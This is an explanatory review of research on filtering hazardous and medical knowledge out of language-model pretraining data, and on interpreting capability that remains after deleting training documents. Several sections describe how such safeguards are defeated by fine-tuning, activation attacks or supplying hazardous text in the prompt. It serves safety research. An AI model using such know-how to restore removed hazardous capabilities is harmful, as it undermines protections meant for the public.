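EleutherAI measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology.

The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they gave three other language models the four options without the question and dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving 868. For the second, they never showed the model the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer given the question, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the question as correct if the right answer scored highest. This version has 1,076 questions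 because it leaves out those that make sense only when the options are visible.

| Filter on web text | Filter on final phase | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list only | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
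| Two-stage | Word list only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, every filtered model came within two points of 25%, the score expected from guessing. With 1,076 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so these scores are indistinguishable from chance. However, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on this version, so filtering had fairly little measurable knowledge to remove.

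The filtered models did better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 34% to 37%, though some of their correct answers were probably still guesses. The three screening models scored 50% to 55% on the full test without seeing the questions. Excluding the 405 questions that all three got right, they scored 27% to 34% on the remaining 868. Guessing from the options alone would therefore probably score above 25% on this version. It's hard to say how far above, because the screening models were much larger than the filtered ones and may be better at spotting clues in the options. Giving the filtered models the options without the questions would measure this more directly.

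Another finding suggests that clues matter. The researchers added documents full of false biology to the final phase, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge further. On most of the tests it didn't, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models guessed better because they had become familiar with the vocabulary.

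The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models seems to reflect a difference in knowledge. The filter might also have removed many question-and-answer documents, leaving the filtered model with less training on the test format. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model with almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap stayed at about ten points.

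The last column averages four tests of broad knowledge, common sense and reading, and shows no consistent loss of general ability. Scores on one of these tests, predicting the last word of a passage, ranged from 47% to 54%, and the unfiltered model scored lowest. Deleting virology papers is unlikely to improve this skill, so differences of several points may well arise by chance. The experiment trained only one model per filter, so it could easily miss a small loss. It also had no control model trained with random documents removed, but the stable general scores make it unlikely that a general loss of ability explains the drop on WMDP-Bio.

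Comparing the filters gives a little information about which documents mattered. In the final phase, the word list deleted almost twice as many documents as the two-stage filter, but the scores on hazardous biology were about the same. The additional documents were apparently not needed for the knowledge these tests measure. An attribution study would also need to find which of the remaining 5% were needed, and this experiment can't show that because it treats them as a single block.

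### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a filter is of limited use if a little fine-tuning undoes its effect. EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the deleted subjects, in runs of up to 10,000 steps. Earlier protection methods, which alter a finished model, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by those methods.

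One of those earlier methods is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it reads hazardous text. Before any tampering, it lowered WMDP-Bio scores about as much as filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. These results are consistent with circuit breaking hiding knowledge the model still has and filtering preventing the model from learning it.

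The filtered models also resisted an attack that directly altered their activations when the researchers scored each answer separately. The same attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that it relied on a general way of picking the right option, which would again mean that multiple-choice scores can rise without the model gaining hazardous knowledge.

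Resistance to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is substantial compared with earlier methods but small in absolute terms, at about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They think collecting good data would be harder, and point out that making the WMDP tests and their accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000.

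Filtering offered no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with each question answerable from its abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. They had evidently kept enough general biology and reading ability to use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

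O'Brien has since written that he worries about companies treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models become more capable. One of his concerns is that a model that can reason well about a supplied document doesn't need to have memorised it.

EleutherAI also tested models with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but fails for tendencies such as complying with any request, which require no particular facts. This is consistent with Rosser and Lee's experiments,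 in which most broad habits persisted after deletion, although those experiments concerned fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are relevant, and it can miss relevant sentences in documents about something else. In an early example, GPT-2 learned basic French from short French quotations in some of the English web pages it was trained on.

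Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether deleting individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on a collection of educational web pages.

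Medical content was scattered widely through this collection, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the researchers' token labels. Deleting those documents would therefore remove a lot of non-medical text and still leave medical passages in other documents.

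The researchers labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two features related to medicine, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of the same features. This method was too slow for the whole corpus, so they trained a much smaller classifier to predict the labels.

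The experiments filtered medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, but raised the loss on biology papers less.

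### Measuring the loss as wasted compute

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

C_filtered / C_match

where C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_match is the compute that the unfiltered model would need.

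Suppose that unfiltered models have the following losses on medical text:

| Training compute | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.00 |
| 10 units | 3.60 |
| 100 units | 3.24 |

If a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.60, an unfiltered model could have matched it with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100/10 = 10. If its loss is 4.00, the slowdown is 100. When the measured loss falls between two rows, the researchers take logarithms of compute and loss, then estimate C_match from a straight line between the two points.

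For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, meaning that extra compute improved a filtered model's knowledge of medicine more slowly than an unfiltered model's.

Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. In the example above, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss about 50% higher than the unfiltered model's. It doesn't mean that the model knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine.

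The 7,000 figure also seems to be extrapolated. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, so compute grows with about the square of the parameter count. The largest model would have used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they trained, so they apparently had to extend the trend line beyond their data. The figure of 30 for document filtering is well within the range of compute they tested.

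### What the medically filtered models could still do

Loss on medical text is also a slightly unfair test of masking, which directly stops the model from learning to predict such text. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian and American medical examinations. All the filtered models scored near chance on both sets. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

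A language model judged the replies to open-ended health questions. Token filtering made correct replies less likely, although the paper gives the reduction as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained without medical documents wrote fluent advice but used "cold" to mean low temperature, not the illness, explaining that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F.

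The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. Probes trained on them to separate medical from non-medical tokens worked almost as well as probes trained on the unfiltered model, especially at larger sizes. But models trained with token filtering were substantially worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They could apparently detect that a text was unfamiliar even though they had learned little about its contents.

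This has a practical use in teaching models to refuse. The researchers taught their largest models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

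Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after token masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

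Document filtering had a much smaller advantage over unlearning in Rathi and Radford's study than in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, and Rathi and Radford measured loss while EleutherAI measured test scores. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it can answer difficult questions about them, so its loss could recover sooner than its test scores.

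*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used filtering as the baseline for a stronger method, which also removed medical text from pretraining but periodically interrupted training to raise the model's loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a filtered model to reach the unfiltered model's loss. Slow relearning can therefore result from active suppression as well as from missing data.

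### When the classifier makes mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, with limits that include filter errors, cost and damage to data quality. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filter errors by flipping a random share of their classifier's labels, which left some medical tokens in the corpus and removed some harmless ones. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data.

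Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. If a researcher flips 5% of its labels, a token ends up correctly labelled when the classifier was right and the label stayed, or when the classifier was wrong and the label flipped:

0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.05 = 0.851

The error rate therefore rises to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering considerably less effective. Further errors did less harm because the filter had already lost much of its effect.

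A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold so that it deletes anything even slightly suspicious. In these experiments, the most aggressive filters deleted up to half of all tokens. They kept medical loss high, and larger models could still learn the other subjects from what was left. But these filters also made the models worse overall.

Random errors may be less harmful than the errors a real filter makes. If a filter misses 10% of medical tokens at random, every medical subject loses about nine tenths of its text. If it misses the same number because it doesn't recognise one branch of medicine, the model can learn that branch almost completely. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the resulting models would have very different abilities.

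Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning. A developer who discovers a missed source late in pretraining therefore can't expect to fix the problem by removing that source from the remaining data.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which a classifier had removed harmful documents. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized and doesn't give the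 share of documents it removed.

At the threshold that Anthropic highlights, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Random guessing scores 25%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% relative reduction, which it calculates from the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The score fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and two thirds of the above-chance score remained. The unfiltered model also did poorly on these questions, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model that knew much more. The researchers tried several filter thresholds and highlighted one that balanced safety and usefulness well. Because they chose it after seeing the test results, the filter may look slightly better than it would on new questions.

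At this threshold, the models' performance did not drop significantly in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results varied more from one threshold to another.

One result suggests that a classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters pretraining data. Before pretraining, the researchers compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written. A large language model with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tested the small one alone and in a two-step combination with the large one. The combination was a worse filter than the small model alone, and even slightly increased the pretrained model's score on the hazardous questions.

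Rathi and Radford found the opposite, that classifiers with higher F1 scores were also better filters when each deleted 20% of the tokens. The results probably differ because Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on real web pages from the collection they were filtering, while Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic answers to exam questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents may have been too different from those answers.

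### Models of proteins and genomes

Developers also filter the training data of models trained on biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model learns to predict the amino acids in a protein, as an ordinary language model predicts words. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

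Neither case is a removal experiment, because there's no matching unfiltered model to compare with. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without its filter. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improves some potentially dangerous abilities, but that improvement alone can't show how much ability the filter had prevented.

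The same study fills this gap by pretraining ESM-2 protein models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measuring how much compute fine-tuning needs to restore the lost ability. This is closer to a proper removal experiment because the models trained on unfiltered data provide a baseline for the ability that filtering could remove.

A developer can select viral sequences from a database by the organism they come from, so there's less doubt about which records belong to the topic than there is with text. But proteins in different organisms can share ancestry and structure, so a model may learn something about an excluded protein from a related one that stayed in the data. If so, even a perfectly accurate topical filter would leave some of the ability it was meant to remove.

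### How much knowledge remains

The table compares the two experiments on hazardous knowledge with published exact scores. The last column gives the filtered model's above-chance score as a share of the unfiltered model's.

| Experiment | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% | None to 16% |
| EleutherAI | Multiple choice, 868 questions | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% | 50–65% |
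| Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) | Multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 67% |

The result in the first row is indistinguishable from the floor on this test. The second is above chance but may partly reflect guessing from clues in the answer options. If the true floor for those questions is 30% instead of 25%, the filtered models kept between 31% and 52% of the measurable knowledge. Anthropic's result is above chance by much more than its margin of error, but some of that gap could also reflect guessing, because Anthropic doesn't report removing guessable questions.

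In the medical experiment, the model trained without medical documents scored near chance on both examinations. That result belongs with the first row, but it doesn't show that the model knew no medicine. The model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute, and it answered common health questions better than the models trained with token filtering. The examinations were evidently too hard to detect the medicine it knew. A hazardous-knowledge test that a weak model can barely pass can miss knowledge in the same way.

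### Choosing the documents by attribution

None of these experiments used attribution to choose which hazardous documents to delete before pretraining. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest this as future work, as do Rathi and Radford. Rathi and Radford say they want to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine, and that their classifier detects medical knowledge as a proxy for this. The filter may therefore miss some influential tokens that don't look medical.

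Where topical filtering already brings the score down to the floor, attribution can't lower it further, but it might achieve the same result by deleting less. The similar scores from the strict and two-stage filters suggest that this is possible. Where a filtered model stays above the floor, attribution might find the general texts it still learns from.

But deleting those texts could do more harm than the original filter. When Yu and colleagues deleted the examples that influence functions ranked highest for 50 facts, the model also lost hundreds of other facts of the same kind. If hazardous answers depend partly on ordinary biology, a filter based on influence may have to remove some of that too. A fair comparison would remove equal amounts of text chosen by topic, by attribution and at random, train a separate model on what remains in each case, and test all three on hazardous and ordinary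 biology.

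## What does leftover capability reveal about missed sources?

If a model can still answer a question after researchers delete the documents credited with the answer and retrain the model, they may have missed other documents that contain the answer. But the model may also be inferring the answer from related text, retaining it from earlier training, or guessing. Each of these can produce the same score after retraining, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

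That score, called the residual capability, is how far the retrained model performs above the floor, which is the score of a model that never had the relevant data. There are five main explanations for it:

- The removal set missed documents that state the fact or teach the skill directly.
- The model infers the answer from related documents, none of which states it.
- The model learned the answer in an earlier stage of training that the deletion didn't cover.
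- The model guesses well or uses a shortcut, such as matching a Persian name with an Iranian city.
- The score is high by chance, because of the random seed or a small number of questions.

### Inference, earlier training and guessing

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that a model can learn a fact that no training document states. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five cities identified only by number. For example, Paris was "City 50337", listed as 16,900 km from Sydney. The well-known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the numbered ones, and the researchers added noise to the distances. The fine-tuned models did better than a baseline on questions about the name of each numbered city, its country and what people ate there.

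Each hidden place had 5,045 training examples, so deleting any one of them would probably have changed almost nothing. A search for documents stating that City 50337 is Paris would have found none. The models did not infer the places reliably, and in another task they failed to learn some mathematical functions from example inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so it may be harder to keep a fact from more capable models.

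Models can infer patterns in their own behaviour too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

Even a perfect deletion can leave a large residual from earlier training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B complied with 39.3% of harmful role-play requests before preference training and 70.0% after it. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If researchers deleted every pair responsible for the rise and repeated only this stage, the rate would probably return to about 39%. A residual of that size would not be evidence that they had missed any pairs.

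Later training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned before. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared a version of OLMo 2 1B that had trained on certain documents with a control version that hadn't. Both versions then went through the same fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and about 89% of the measurable effect of having seen the documents remained. This effect reflects exposure to particular texts, so its persistence is only indirect evidence that facts and skills survive as well.

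Yu and colleagues used a simple check for guessing in their sorting task, where one property of an item, such as a red strap, decides which of two queues it goes to. Before fine-tuning, the model almost always chose whichever queue the question named first, and so got half the answers right. To see whether a fine-tuned model was using the rule, they changed one property at a time and calculated

selectivity = (how often changing the deciding property changes the answer) − (how often changing an irrelevant property does)

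A model that gives the same answer for every suitcase has a selectivity of zero, even if most of its answers are right. Accuracy was 69% and selectivity 39% with three training documents per rule, rising to 96% and 90% with 50 documents. If selectivity fell to zero after a deletion while accuracy stayed above half, the model would no longer be using the rule.

### A deletion that missed some of the Persian text

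*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of what a model learned in English it can use in Persian. To measure this, the researchers had to delete facts from the Persian training data and check that the model could no longer learn them there.

They started with a 572-million-parameter model pretrained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English to limit forgetting. They then tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. Each question had one right answer and four wrong ones chosen to be close to it. For place of death, the wrong answers were cities in the region that the person's name suggested. They counted as the model's answer the option whose sentence had the highest probability under the model, averaged over five wordings.

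Oji and colleagues trained one model on each version of the Persian text. The "subject" is the person or thing a fact is about, and the "object" is the answer. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the same model answered them correctly in English.

| Persian text deleted | Share of tokens deleted | Persian accuracy, all facts | Facts known in English | Facts not known in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
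| No Persian training at all | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Sentences naming subject and object together | 0.61% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Every sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Random sentences naming no subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Randomly deleting 8% of the text left accuracy almost unchanged, so losing that much text did no measurable harm by itself. The drops in accuracy after the other deletions must come mainly from the particular sentences deleted.

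The floor is the English-only model's score of 26.0%, although random guessing among five options would score only 20%. The model trained on all the Persian text scored 20.6 points above this floor. Deleting the sentences that named both the subject and the object removed 6.6 of those points, and deleting every sentence that named the subject removed 14.2. The wider deletion left 31% of the above-floor score. With 20% as the floor, it would seem to have left 47%.

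After the narrower deletion, the model could have been using facts it had learned from English or learning them from Persian text that the deletion had missed. To separate these explanations, Oji and colleagues looked at the facts it got wrong in English, which it was unlikely to be carrying over. Accuracy on these facts was 30.1% after the narrower deletion but 24.4% when they deleted every sentence naming the subject, close to the 24.1% of the model with no Persian training. The narrower deletion had apparently left Persian text from which the model learned some of these facts.

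Oji and colleagues think the model learned these facts from information spread across sentences. If one sentence introduces Einstein and the next says he died in Princeton, neither contains both names, so the narrower rule doesn't delete them. They also split sentences of more than 300 characters into smaller pieces before searching, so the search could have missed a long sentence if the two names fell in different pieces.

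This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Each model got only about 240 of the 500 facts wrong in English, so each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 5.7-point difference could be chance. The model trained after random deletion also scored 30.1% on these facts, and the one trained on all the Persian text scored only 32.1%, so there was little Persian knowledge for any deletion to remove.

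Across all 500 facts, the wider deletion lowered accuracy by a further 7.6 points. This drop is less likely to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. A model trained without Einstein's name in Persian may be unable to connect the name with what it learned about him in English, even if the extra deleted sentences contained nothing about where he died. This isn't a problem for facts the model never learned in English, so the smaller group is still the better test for missed text.

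Oji and colleagues tried to keep the names familiar by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that mentioned the subject but gave no relevant facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. With question-and-answer prompts, however, replacement did 2.9 points better than deletion, so it's unclear whether familiarity with the name helps.

### What remained after the wider deletion

Most of the remaining 6.4 points probably came from the English data, so no deletion from the Persian text could have removed them. After the wider deletion, the model did 15.5 points better on facts it could answer in English than on those it couldn't. The same gap was only 3.4 points for the English-only model, which suggests that the larger gap didn't arise simply because those facts were easier. Among facts the model could answer in English, Persian accuracy was near the floor for subjects with fewer than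 1,000 mentions in the English data and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million.

Guessing also affects how large the residual appears. When Oji and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random from the same type of fact, accuracy after the wider deletion was 42.4% instead of 32.4%. Names made these questions easier to guess, since a Persian name makes an Iranian city more likely than most cities on the list. The English-only model also scored higher, at 31.4% instead of 26.0%. A researcher who used the easier questions and measured from 20% would report a residual of 22.4 points, more than three times the 6.4 points found by using the harder questions and measuring from the English-only model's 26.0%.

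A Persian-only model trained without any sentences naming the subjects would be a better floor than the English-only model, which could barely read the questions. The Persian-only model could read them and use the cues in Persian names, but would have had little chance to learn the facts in either language. Oji and colleagues trained a Persian-only model, but on the full Persian text.

### A rare phrase learned without any examples

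The leftover capability had a different cause in a study of English grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 of these phrases in a corpus of 100 million tokens, about one for every 4,700 utterances, then deleted them all and trained new models from scratch.

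A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed on all four comparisons with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of items, and models trained without any of the phrases still passed 47%.

Several of the usual explanations for the leftover capability don't fit. The models had no earlier training, and the scores are averages over three seeds. Shortcuts based on short word sequences aren't enough either, since models that only counted sequences of up to two or four words scored 0%.

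Misra and Mahowald also considered whether their search had missed some of the phrases. In a final check by hand, it had found 17 of 18. To be cautious, they assumed that it had missed 300 in the whole corpus and tested how much the models could learn from that many. They replaced 300 of the real phrases with versions in an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days". The models became hardly any better at recognising that order, so they concluded that missed phrases didn't explain the 47%. But ordinary English contains little that would help a model learn the ungrammatical order, so 300 real phrases might have taught the models more.

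A further comparison supports their conclusion. Models trained on a corpus with all the real phrases replaced by the ungrammatical version scored about 43% on the real order and 37% on the ungrammatical one. The models must have learned the real order from something else in the corpus.

To find the source of the leftover capability, Misra and Mahowald deleted related constructions along with the phrases themselves, adding other text to keep the amount of training the same. These included "a few days" and sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Deleting them made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting a much larger amount of random text did less harm.

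Deleting phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, even though they look more like the target than "a few days" does. A researcher who chose related text by its resemblance to the target would probably have started with these phrases.

Sentences containing "a few days" are missed sources in that they help the model learn the phrase, but even a more careful search for the phrase itself would not find them. Deleting them would remove a lot of ordinary English. It's unclear whether the deletion would lower the score to 6.25%, because Misra and Mahowald deleted one type of related construction at a time and reported how likely the phrases became, not accuracy on the test.

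### Why finding 90% of the documents may not be enough

If a fact is common, removing nearly all of its sources can still leave enough for the model to learn it. Kandpal and colleagues compared the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in its training data. Accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to just over 55% for those with about 10,000. That is roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents.

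Suppose deleting documents moved a question back down this curve. Deleting a share r of its relevant documents would then lower accuracy by

10 × log₁₀(1 / (1 − r)) percentage points

For a question that starts with 10,000 documents and an accuracy of 55%, this gives:

| Share deleted | Documents left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 52% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 99% | 100 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25% |

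An attribution method that found 90% of a fact's sources would look excellent on a retrieval benchmark, but deleting those sources and retraining would lower the model's score by only about 10 points. Deleting 99% of them would lower it by about 20.

These figures are only illustrative, because the curve compares different questions and doesn't show what happens to any one question when its documents are deleted. Questions with 10,000 relevant documents tend to concern famous people and places. Deleting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer would leave many others that mention just one of them, so the real loss could be smaller.

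Rare questions don't seem to be inherently harder. On another set of questions, Kandpal and colleagues found that people given background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. Their retraining experiment also gives some evidence that the documents cause the higher accuracy.

Which documents are left matters as well as how many. Misra and Mahowald split their 2,448 phrases into two halves, one with more varied words, and trained models on each half. Greater variety generally helped models learn the construction. A keyword search is likely to miss documents with unusual wording, which may be the ones that help a model generalise.

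A larger model may also learn more from the documents that the deletion missed. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses.

### When the score falls to the floor

The residual can be zero even when the model retains the knowledge, because the test may fail to elicit it. After Oji and colleagues deleted every Persian sentence naming the subjects, their model scored 32.4% in Persian but still 51.6% in English. A developer who tested it only in Persian would conclude that it had learned few of the facts.

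General damage to a model can also look like the loss of one ability. The models that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned for their benchmark learned invented facts well, but the three tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, scored between 19.7% and 33.9%, down from the original model's 49.5%. Random guessing scores about 11%. The models put at least 99% of their probability on valid answer letters, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the models had lost knowledge and not just the ability to answer in the right format. Fine-tuning caused this damage, but the same checks would help after a deletion.

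Training may also have been too short for the model to learn the ability, with or without the deleted documents. Li and colleagues warn that deleting documents can itself shorten training. Some models would lack the ability even if trained on the full data. Rathi and Radford's smaller models were too weak on medical exams, even when trained on unfiltered data, to show whether filtering had any effect. In the Persian experiment, accuracy on places of death was near or below the floor in every model, including the one trained on everything, so a low score after the deletion isn't evidence that the deletion worked.

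### Tests that separate the explanations

If researchers suspect they missed some sources, they can delete more documents from the same ranking. If the ability then falls faster than when they delete the same amount at random, the lower-ranked documents contained something the ability depends on. This could still be related text, like the sentences with "a few days". If the ability stops falling, the ranking may have run out of useful documents while many remain elsewhere, as seems to have happened with TRAK's published ranking in the deletion test by Yu and colleagues.

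A wider deletion rule doesn't depend on the ranking. It exposed the missed text in the Persian experiment, but it deleted so much that the drop in accuracy could have had more than one cause. An intermediate rule, such as deleting every paragraph that contains both names, would catch statements that run across two sentences but leave most other mentions of the subject in place. If accuracy fell as far as it did under the wider rule, missed statements would be a more likely cause than unfamiliar names.

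Researchers can also repeat the attribution on the retrained model. In the earlier example of a fact in two documents, B may get a low score because A contains the same fact. Once A is removed, the model depends on B for the fact, and a good method should rank B highly. Gradient methods may also find B more easily, because the model is often less certain of the answer after the deletion.

Later rounds will probably find a smaller share of the sources that remain, because the documents the method misses once tend to be the kind it handles badly. Even if every round found 90% of the remaining sources, reducing 10,000 documents to 10 would take three rounds, and each round requires another retraining. An attribution method also returns a ranked list even when the model's answer is a guess or comes from earlier training, so a plausible list doesn't prove that sources remain.

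Adding documents back tests whether suspected sources are enough to restore the ability. Rosser and Lee did this for refusal in OLMo 3. Oji and colleagues could test their explanation by taking the corpus with every subject deleted and restoring only the passages where subject and object appear in neighbouring sentences. If accuracy on facts the model lacks in English rose from 24% towards 30%, those passages would be a likely source of the difference. The test would need about 500 such facts, twice as many as the study had, for a difference that large to be about two standard errors. It would also need a control that restored an equal number of random passages about the same subjects. Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the original model learned the facts from those passages, since it might have learned them elsewhere first.

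Relearning speed can reveal knowledge that an ordinary test misses. Researchers fine-tune the retrained model on the deleted subject and compare its progress with that of a model that never had the data. If the retrained model improves faster, it probably kept something useful. The starting score alone isn't enough to show this. Rathi and Radford found that a model that had unlearned medicine recovered faster than their filtered models, even though it started with a much higher loss on medical text. They used the fastest learning rate for each model, because a badly chosen rate could make a model seem to have lost more than it had.

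Faster relearning doesn't show where the knowledge came from, since missed documents, related text and earlier training could all cause it. It's also hard to get a comparison model that never had the data, because researchers would have to make it by deletion too, and a missed source could affect both models. They could instead train the retrained model on a mixture of deleted facts and invented ones of the same kind, and see which it learns faster. But a true birthplace may be easier to learn than an invented one because it fits the person's name and nationality, even if the deletion removed every document that stated it.
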